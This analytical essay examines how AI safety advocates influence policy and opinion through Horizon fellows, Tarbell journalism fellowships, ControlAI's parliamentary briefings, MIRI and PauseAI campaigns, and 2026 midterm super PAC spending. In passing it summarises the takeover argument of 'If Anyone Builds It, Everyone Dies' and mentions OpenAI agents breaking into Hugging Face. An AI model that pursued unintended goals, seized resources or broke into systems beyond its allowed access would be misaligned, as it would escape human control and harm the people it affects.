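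### How well Hayek's description fits policy staff

Ordinary congressional aides closely resemble what Hayek called second-hand dealers in ideas. They cover many subjects, are specialists in few of them and decide what reaches someone more powerful. Horizon's stated purpose is to replace some of this amateur judgement with expertise. A fellow who has built AI systems is a specialist when explaining to a senator how they work, so Hayek's term does not apply. The same fellow may know little about licensing law or Chinese industry, and on those subjects is much closer to a dealer. Horizon also takes historians and lawyers, some of whom know AI mainly from reading.

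Fellows can still fit Hayek's description even though elected officials can overrule them, because his journalists answered to proprietors and his civil servants to ministers. Fellows differ more from Hayek's dealers in their audience. The dealers changed what a whole society took for granted, while a fellow working as a legislative aide writes for one legislator, usually in private, and constituents may never know about the fellow.

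It is harder to tell how fellows judge ideas. Raji told Politico that effective altruists in Washington were "so homogenous in their ideology", which would suggest that they accept ideas that fit a shared outlook. But some fellows wrote against apocalyptic arguments, which is evidence that her description doesn't fit the whole programme. Nobody has published a survey of what fellows believe when they arrive and whether a year in government changes their views.

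Fellows also work on a much shorter timescale than Hayek's theory suggests. They may have only months to influence a bill, which may expire at the end of the session. If Horizon resembles Hayek's strategy at all, it does so through former fellows who stay in Washington. Some of them will hire staff and run committees in the 2040s, and by then people will probably not ask who paid their first salary there.

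## The Tarbell fellowships for journalists

Horizon's main funder has also funded journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains reporters to cover AI and pays their salaries while they work at established news outlets. It also awards grants for individual stories and runs its own publication, Transformer. Hayek put journalists first on his list of second-hand dealers in ideas, so his theory should fit this part of the movement's work better than any other.

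### How the fellowship works

Crosson started Tarbell after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people set up new charities. He had earlier co-founded Training for Good. Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in a newsletter hostile to Tarbell, describes Training for Good as an effective altruist training group. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and it announced 21 more in September 2026.

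Pay has also risen. An early Tarbell Center donation page mentions a stipend of up to $50,000. The center's *Fellowship* page for fellows starting in 2027 lists $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for reporters with at least seven years' experience.

Tarbell gives applicants a work test and interviews them before newsrooms do, so editors choose among people it has already assessed. Successful applicants begin Tarbell's full-time remote course on AI and journalism in June. The course lasts about nine weeks and leads up to a week-long summit. Fellows then work in a newsroom from September to May, and some stay for another year.

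Host outlets have included Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian, The Verge, MIT Technology Review and the South China Morning Post. In a 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center reported 25 placements and said that 42% of former full-time fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Some of the others were freelancing or had extended their placements at Tarbell's expense. A host can also take over a fellow's salary. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* announced that the newsletter had hired Kai Williams, whose work there Tarbell had previously paid for.

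Tarbell's reporting grants run from $1,000 to $20,000. Topics for summer 2026 included the leading AI companies, AI policy, military use, jobs and China (Otoibhi, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). Freelancers could apply without an outlet lined up, but Tarbell preferred projects meant for established and influential publications.

Transformer differs from Tarbell's other work in that it has no editor outside Tarbell. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, was a news editor at The Economist and came to Tarbell in 2024 as a journalist in residence. Tarbell wanted Transformer to become the main source of AI news for decision-makers in government and industry, and in 2025 hoped to increase its subscribers from 6,000 to more than 40,000. Transformer published the 2026 article on Congress's lack of AI expertise, which discussed privately funded fellowships. Coefficient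 Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and Horizon.

### The donors and what they were paying for

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $23.1 million (89%) of this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund about $590,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

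In August 2026, Fox News gave a much lower figure for Coefficient's support, a little over $4.7 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan attack on Tarbell. Fox may have missed the largest grant. Amuse on X, which used Manifund's database, dates $16.8 million of Coefficient's money to February 2026. But the earlier grants alone come to $6.3 million, so missing that grant would explain only part of the difference.

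Tarbell's rules bar donations from the leading AI companies, but its donors have ties to one of them, Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it too. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Critics conclude that Tarbell's donors have a financial reason to want bad press for Anthropic's rivals. Moving the stake weakens that motive but doesn't remove it, because the couple would have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose. Moskovitz has said he invested to promote safety, and in November 2026 he urged every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, to slow down.

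The donors' convictions probably matter more than their shares. In its Manifund appeal, Tarbell wrote that advanced AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and could bring AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems or mass unemployment. It wanted reporters who could recognise "warning shots", incidents that give early evidence of a larger danger. Most of the reasons it gave for why newsrooms would otherwise cover AI badly concerned money, but one was that journalists doubted AI could transform the world within 20 years or threaten society. Tarbell thought a key cause was that few journalists had studied the evidence.

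Tarbell raised money on the general donation site Every.org in the same year. That appeal, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, listed deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams first, then pandemics and human extinction. It did not list sceptical journalists as a problem. Charities often stress different things to different donors, and the two versions don't contradict each other. But the Manifund version better explains why people worried about catastrophe supported Tarbell. They hoped that better-informed reporters would take the danger more seriously.

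The 12 stories Tarbell chose to show donors on Every.org were more varied than that aim might suggest. Judging by the headlines, one was about a catastrophe (an engineered pandemic) and two were about testing the safety of AI models. The rest covered topics such as energy use, a defence company's ambitions in Britain, gambling agents and a scientist's move to China.

### The $10 million pledge

Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported for Semafor that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Much of the change was that Tarbell would now fund whole newsrooms and projects. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell plans most grants to be between $50,000 and $500,000, with a few possibly in the millions.

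The first two grants went to NPR projects, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000. When NPR announced the show in September (NPR, 2026), Roose complained that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying". He told Semafor that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions.

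A grant of this size gives Tarbell a different kind of influence than a fellowship does. An editor who dislikes a fellow's work can reject it and lose very little, but a show that depends on a funder for several hundred thousand dollars has more reason to consider whether the funder will renew the grant, even if the funder never mentions an episode.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025, about a month before it announced large layoffs. That autumn the fellow reported that OpenAI had quietly issued legal threats to non-profits that had criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor.

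OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter but did not dispute the reporting, according to Tani (2025) in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. NBC then quietly added a note disclosing the connection. Tani made the dispute public in Semafor on 7 December, and the Washington Examiner published an article critical of Tarbell at about the same time. Crosson replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment.

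OpenAI was right about the disclosure. On Manifund's figures, the institute had supplied only about 2% of Tarbell's money by then, and NBC's editors were responsible for the story. But the institute was a party to the dispute, and readers could reasonably want to know that it helped fund the organisation paying the reporter. Crosson was also right that the complaint gave no reason to doubt the facts, but an accurate story can still need a disclosure.

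Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought fellows elsewhere had produced real scoops, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

### Uneven disclosure

Outlets other than NBC have varied in what they disclose. That August, Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that Time and The Verge were not telling readers about the fellows' funding. By November, The Verge's practice seems to have improved, or at least to have been inconsistent, since even Amuse on X acknowledges that a Verge page identified the reporter Robert Hart as a senior Tarbell fellow. The Dispatch names Tarbell in its fellow's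 biography, and *Machine Gods* credits it at the end of episodes.

Tarbell asks host newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel, and publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. It could make that newsroom disclosure a condition of its funding, which would take little effort and answer the Fox complaint almost entirely.

A biography that calls someone a Tarbell fellow is still of limited use to a reader who has never heard of Tarbell. NBC's note was more helpful because it named the donor that appeared in the story. Editors could name a donor whenever that donor, or a company in which it has a large stake, is part of the story, since naming every donor under every article would be excessive. These disclosures would often involve OpenAI and Anthropic.

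### Whether Tarbell shapes coverage

Tarbell says it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own decisions and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays for. Crosson says that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that fellows answer to editors at their own outlets, though none would speak on the record. Tarbell's critics, who have good reason to look for one, have not reported a case in which it ordered, changed or stopped a story. Freedom Bunker concedes that no grant record connects any money to a particular article or episode.

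This is fairly good evidence that Tarbell does not give orders. But critics also object to decisions Tarbell makes before a fellow writes anything, which the firewalls do not address. The education writer Downes observed that Tarbell has already exercised influence by selecting the fellows. The dispute over Horizon's congressional fellows centered on the same issue.

Tarbell's money is for hiring AI reporters, though an editor free to spend it might have hired someone to cover schools. This is the programme's stated purpose, and nobody disputes it. The restriction can matter a great deal at an outlet that is cutting staff. NBC's fellow was paid from outside NBC while colleagues were about to lose their jobs, so the AI beat had some protection that other beats lacked.

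Tarbell's choice of fellows is harder to judge. Tarbell says it evaluates applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but it also believes that sceptical journalists are mostly people who have not studied the evidence. Selectors who believe this could mistake an applicant's doubts for a lack of understanding. In Field's survey, researchers who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried, but the link was weak, so an applicant's doubts are not a reliable sign of ignorance. Tarbell could help outsiders check its selection by publishing what applicants and fellows believed about AI risk when they applied.

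Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's reporters had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He stressed that he didn't mean they agreed with him. He was not a neutral judge, since he liked how the reporters had treated him and was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, but fewer factual errors would benefit readers whatever they think about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure that Tarbell was needed, since there was already plenty of technology reporting and more every day.

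The main attempt to examine what fellows write is in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its reporters reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Other common subjects were chatbots that might encourage self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use. The newspaper counted all of these as concerns that effective altruists like to see in the press.

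That category is too broad to be much use. Many people who worry about deepfakes and energy use, including Gebru and Bender, think talk of extinction is a distraction. The newspaper also did not compare the fellows with anyone else. A reporter whose job is to cover AI will write about AI regulation whoever pays, and the Examiner noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every outlet a commercial reason to run them. The Examiner also found some positive stories. The South China Morning Post's fellow, for example, wrote about a Chinese company that had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later about a study suggesting that flattering chatbots might harm mental health.

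The Examiner's other example was The Argument, a centre-left outlet that published pieces critical of AI companies after Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million in 2025 for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Examiner treated this as more evidence of influence, but the grant was not for articles about AI, and a policy opinion magazine would probably have written about AI companies that year anyway.

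### The coverage of Nvidia in November 2026

A much larger argument broke out a month after the NPR grants. Democracy Now!'s *Parasitic Technology* (2026) recounted that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence officials accused of spying. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later and said senior officials had told it he posed no risk to national security. According to Freedom Bunker, the Wall Street Journal had also retreated from key parts of its reporting on the spying claim and said there was no evidence that Beijing had given the woman any task.

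Huang had been a prominent critic of warnings about AI risk, and Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed over limits on chip exports to China. His defenders therefore looked at who had funded the coverage. They pointed out that Hashim had called for Huang's resignation in Transformer on 9 November, and that four Tarbell fellows at four outlets published articles about the affair the next day. Kevin Bass, a researcher who had been tracking groups connected to Anthropic, counted 16 pieces from the fellows at seven outlets. *Machine Gods* covered the story in five of its first 11 episodes.

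These numbers are less striking than they look. The seven reporters produced sixteen pieces in almost four weeks, a little over two each, on what was then the biggest business story in technology. The five episodes of *Machine Gods* came out between 4 and 18 November, and a twice-weekly show makes about that many in two weeks. Six New York Times reporters, none of them Tarbell fellows, had broken the spying story on 29 October. Amuse on X claims that the four articles of 10 November carried "one message", but by its own description one explained who the woman was and another considered what the affair would mean for the contest over chips. To show that Tarbell's money had made a difference, Bass would have needed to count the pieces other technology reporters wrote in the same weeks.

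The critics' best evidence is that fellows at USA Today and The Dispatch both quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that lists Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund among its supporters. A reader of both articles might have thought that two reporters had separately found the same independent expert, without knowing that all three had some of the same donors. Fedasiuk may well have been a sensible person to call, and reporters often call whoever their competitors have just quoted, but the shared funding would be hard for any reader to discover.

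Hashim's article was an opinion piece in Transformer, which Tarbell owns, so Tarbell cannot say that another organisation's editors were in charge, as it does of the fellows. Transformer does disclose on its ethics page that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Owning a publication that demands a chief executive's resignation makes it harder for Tarbell to present itself as a neutral supporter of other people's reporting, even if Hashim reached his view on his own.

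### Money from AI companies and the Pulitzer Center

AI companies also fund journalism, mostly in a different form. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. With Microsoft, it backs a Lenfest Institute programme that pays for AI fellowships at ten news organisations over two years. ProPublica used its places to hire two engineers to explore how AI could help with investigations, though Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded those positions.

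This programme gives its funders less control over coverage than Tarbell's does, because an engineer who builds a tool for searching documents does not decide what a newspaper prints about OpenAI. But the conflict of interest is more direct, because OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI, and a newsroom that relies on their products and grants may hesitate to offend them. If OpenAI thought NBC's readers should know about the Future of Life Institute's small donation to Tarbell, readers of the newsrooms OpenAI supports should know about that support for the same reason.

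The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting, pays journalists to investigate AI because it has a very different view of AI's problems. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it introduced nine fellows for 2026–27, who receive up to $25,000 each over ten months to investigate data centres and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the models that governments use to make decisions. The Center said that large technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives", and that reporting on AI's real and current effects had never been more important.

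Like Tarbell, Pulitzer chooses its beat based on a conviction, but it is more open about wanting results, since each fellow must also write a plan for how communities and policymakers will use the findings. The two organisations differ most in whom they hope to reach. Pulitzer's fellows work for outlets in countries such as Indonesia, Malawi, Colombia and Jordan, and take their findings back to the people affected. Tarbell's partner newsrooms are in cities such as Washington, London, San Francisco and Hong Kong, where many of the people who make decisions about AI live.

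Both programmes choose a beat, as does most non-profit reporting on health or the climate, and that alone doesn't make the journalism illegitimate. A more reasonable worry is the size of one funder relative to others. Many small funders with different convictions would roughly balance each other, but one that can spend $10 million on AI journalism in little more than a year may have no counterweight of similar size except the AI companies' publicity budgets.

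### How to measure the effect on coverage

A fair version of the Examiner's review would compare each fellow's articles with those by staff reporters covering AI at the same outlet in the same months. Reviewers who did not know which articles came from fellows would sort them all by subject, experts quoted and kind of danger discussed, keeping loss of control separate from deepfakes or job losses.

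To measure how much a fellow changes an outlet's coverage, researchers would have to count everything the outlet publishes before and after the fellow joins. Even a large difference between fellows and their colleagues would not be enough, because the colleagues may write less on a subject once a fellow covers it. In an invented example, an outlet publishes 200 articles a year on AI, and 20 of them (10%) discuss loss of control. A fellow joins and writes 40 more, of which 12 (30%) discuss it. If the staff reporters' coverage stays the same, the outlet's total rises to 32 out of 240, or 13%. If they leave the subject to the fellow and write only 10 articles on it themselves, the total is 22 out of 240, or 9%.

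It would also help to separate the effect of the fellowship from Tarbell's choice of fellows. Many fellows have published work before they apply. If they already wrote more about catastrophic risk than other reporters did, the difference comes from selection. If their subjects change only after the summer course, the course or the placement is responsible. Comparing fellows with finalists who found reporting jobs without Tarbell would account for everyone writing more about dangerous AI after the security incidents of 2026.

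Both sides would find this easy to support, because the articles are public and Tarbell already keeps lists of its fellows and the stories it has funded.

### Hayek's journalists and Tarbell's

A general reporter who covers AI one month and elections the next is almost exactly what Hayek meant by a second-hand dealer in ideas. Tarbell is trying to train reporters with more expertise. A fellow who spends a summer studying AI and then nine months reporting on it will know far more about it than most colleagues, and some fellows specialized in another subject before they became reporters. But fellows still depend on researchers for nearly everything they report, so they remain second-hand dealers on the hardest questions, such as whether a future system could escape control.

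Hayek argued that capitalist-owned newspapers drifted towards socialism because their owners had little control over their writers. If the same is true of Tarbell, its donors could not dictate a fellow's articles even if they tried, and would not need to if they had chosen people who already shared their outlook. On this theory, a firewall that bars donors from interfering with stories protects readers from the less important kind of influence. Whether fellows share an outlook would matter more, and the mixture of stories they have written suggests that they do so less than critics claim.

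It is unclear how the fellows come to their views. Tarbell assumes that journalists will worry more about AI once they have looked at the evidence, which is how specialists are supposed to change their minds. But newcomers who first hear the evidence in a course funded by people worried about AI may also absorb the funders' general view of the subject. Hobbhahn's remark that the fellows probe the limitations of his work is some evidence that they think critically about what they are told.

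Tarbell has also mostly aimed at a smaller audience than the general public, whose opinions Hayek expected journalists to change. Tarbell wrote Transformer for people in power, and Amuse on X quotes grant criteria that favor stories seen by "people with decision-making power". The grant to *Machine Gods* is closer to Hayek's strategy, because the show is free and most public radio listeners have no part in making AI policy.

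## Campaigns aimed directly at legislators and voters

After ChatGPT came out, part of the AI safety movement stopped waiting for researchers, reporters and aides to pass on its case and took it directly to politicians and the public. Most public radio listeners have no part in making AI policy, but they can vote for the people who do. Hayek would have expected little from appeals to voters, since he thought conservative groups had usually failed when they tried to reach voters directly.

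### ControlAI in the British parliaments

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which it means AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. It began briefing British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its advisers wrote to members who had never heard of them, kept writing when nobody replied, and asked at the end of each meeting who else might be interested.

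In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described briefing over 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures in the first months of this work. She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting a speech. One aide told her it was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it.

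These briefings still relied on an intermediary. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and so rarely has anyone to check a visitor's claims. An adviser who briefs an MP for 45 minutes chooses which experiments and newspaper articles the MP sees, much as an aide would.

García Martínez also relied on the scientists, because she thought she lacked the standing to persuade anyone of extinction risk on her own. She began by showing members the list of people who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. After they had taken in the names, she explained why those people were worried. The movement's most direct campaign therefore built on its earlier work with scientists.

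ControlAI asked each politician to sign a short statement. Staff and MPs warned early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians had done so by February 2026, according to her follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. The wording helped, because signatories only had to say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, without saying themselves that AI might cause it. They did have to agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, which was already in Labour's manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out.

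By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them in Westminster. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza (2026) credited this to about three advisers and more than 160 meetings. Just under half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier. If each meeting was with one new politician, the meetings would account for only about 80 signatures, so many of the others probably signed by email or before their meeting.

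The assessment by lgonza and a co-author ranked ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns. Both disclosed that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures along with MPs. About 46 of the signatories were MPs, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that signed up 192 MPs in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year. But MPs already knew the subjects of those two campaigns well, while ControlAI had to explain its subject from the beginning.

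The signatures led to activity in Parliament but no law. The Lords held two debates. In January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with the same aim as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft the group had offered to any member willing to take it up. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

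The government refused to back a ban, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was open to narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

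Burnham later told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point, and promised to make human control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he drew on conversations with the heads of AI laboratories and with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which had briefed him by letter. So insiders seem to have been the more immediate influence on him. None of the four guardrails he proposed was a ban. The letter from 70 parliamentarians may have made it easier for him to speak out, but ControlAI had much less access to ministers than the industry did. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

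### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent most of its existence on theoretical research that few people read. In March 2023 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. The following January, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. Its leaders had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time, so the best remaining hope was for governments to stop the development of more capable systems. They had also learned from the events of 2023 that officials and the public were more willing to listen than they had expected.

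In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that engineers grow an AI by training it and do not design its inner workings, so nobody can choose the goals it ends up with. Those goals would differ from the intended ones, just as people evolved to seek nourishing food but came to enjoy sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with such goals would have its own uses for the resources people need to live, and would be able to take them. They therefore want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence.

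This is a much stronger claim than most researchers would accept, judging by the AI Impacts surveys. But Yudkowsky and Soares addressed the public directly in a book, which, unlike an open letter, needs only its authors' agreement, so they could state exactly what they believed. They still needed reviewers and podcasts to spread the argument, since most people who know of a book like this probably heard about it through them.

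PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and letters to politicians in support of an international pause. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, said his earlier work in environmental policy had taught him not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He objected to people in AI safety who treated some companies as "good guys". He also thought most Americans already favoured a pause, so PauseAI only had to turn their agreement into action.

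Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said its protests were often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi found a one-day protest so ineffective that he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week.

### The case against each strategy

Transformer has an interest in this debate because it belongs to the Tarbell Center, whose main donor has also paid for much of the inside game. Its article nevertheless quoted activists at length. In February 2026 it also published *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026), an opinion piece by a Labour peer who named ControlAI among the groups demanding a ban.

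Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Insiders could cite Biden's executive order, the AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act as successes. But Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Politicians lose very little by repealing measures that few voters have heard of. Opponents can also portray quiet influence as capture, as critics of Horizon and Tarbell did, because the public never saw the arguments.

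The researcher Anton Leicht argued that people with crude slogans and unworkable proposals would take over a mass movement, and that responsible organisations would suffer by association with protesters who looked like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, gave the example of data centres' water use, where AI safety advocates and other opponents of AI often disagree about the facts. De Simone was determined to avoid the kind of partisan split that climate change had produced in America. Transformer published its article after OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. PauseAI and Stop AI, the group the activist was said to belong to, condemned violence.

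Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that technical people underestimate the public. She pointed to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, but her organisation credited them with drawing far more attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK took hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery, which would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

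ControlAI's campaign avoids most of the objections to mass movements. It has one demand, supporters in several parties and no need to agree with opponents of data centres. But a government can easily ignore it, because an MP who signs a statement does not show ministers that any seats are at risk. Voters can show this only in large numbers.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, dominated the contest to reach voters on AI in the American elections of November 2026. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

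| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

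These totals may change because committees were still filing reports in early December, according to The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026).

The win rates are weak evidence of which side was more persuasive. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI, and most of them would have won without its help. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June even though his supporters in the AI contest outspent his opponents almost two to one. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks then largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. Pressure from insiders also affected the campaign aimed at voters. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after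 OpenAI employees objected.

A campaign aimed at the public can also attract the charge of capture. Public First campaigned in elections for the regulation of AI companies, and an AI company was one of its major funders. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network.

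### What worried the voters

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the question was about data centres, which 23% called crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called a major factor. The result therefore cannot be treated as a measure of concern about AI itself, since a voter angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence.

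Voters were also hostile to AI in general. Two-thirds told NBC that it would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who held this view also tended to oppose a data centre in their community. Either view could have led to the other. CBS and NBC have usually shared exit polling, so their similar results may not be independent.

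The best evidence about why people oppose data centres comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, and asked people to explain their views in their own words. The most common answer was damage to the environment, at 28%, followed by noise and other quality-of-life effects at 15%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills. One person who expressed distrust wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what AI safety campaigners say. Most of the other answers concerned water, noise and money, which people could notice without reading warnings from scientists.

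The timing also suggests that local costs mattered early. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) described power bills and data centers as election issues a year before the midterms, and eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Democrats had just ousted two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, where monthly power bills had gone up six times in two years.

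But a bill shows how much a household owes, not why the price rose. Analysts told AP that prices were going up for several reasons, including repairs to the grid and protection against storms and wildfires. Voters usually heard that data centres were to blame from a candidate, a neighbour or a local reporter. These people fit Hayek's idea of a second-hand dealer fairly well, though they were passing on a complaint about prices rather than a theory about AI. Voters also knew about the year's security incidents only through the news. Those incidents and the September warnings may explain why some of the two-thirds expected harm, but no published poll separates their effect from that of worries about jobs, deepfakes or the companies' owners.

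It is even harder to tell how many votes the issue changed. People can call a subject a major factor when a pollster raises it and still care more about something else. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) found that the economy and disapproval of Trump drove the Democratic victory, and that his tariffs and military action against Iran were also unpopular. The August researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres by then, so some voters may have chosen a candidate and then adopted her view.

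Pollsters could separate some of these causes by repeatedly questioning the same people, some in counties with a planned data centre and others in similar counties without one. A warning from a scientist or an engineer who has resigned should affect both groups, while local construction should mainly affect people in the counties with a planned data centre. Before mentioning data centres, pollsters would also need to ask open questions about what people feared and where they had heard of it.

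The ballot measures show the difficulty of working with allies who have other aims. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures against data centres and related construction, including a six-month moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. These measures may raise the industry's costs, but a company can build in another state and train the same model there with no additional safety testing. The issue has begun to divide the parties, though less than climate change has. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres.

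Still, voters gave politicians a reason to act that scientists' signatures had not. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said in the syndicated report that NDTV Profit republished that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and they would then need Trump's signature.

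Voters have also left most of the details open. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting proposed legislation on advanced AI to include audits of recursive self-improvement. People in the August survey talked mostly about water, noise and bills, so the audit provision probably came from researchers, company staff or the aides who had listened to them.
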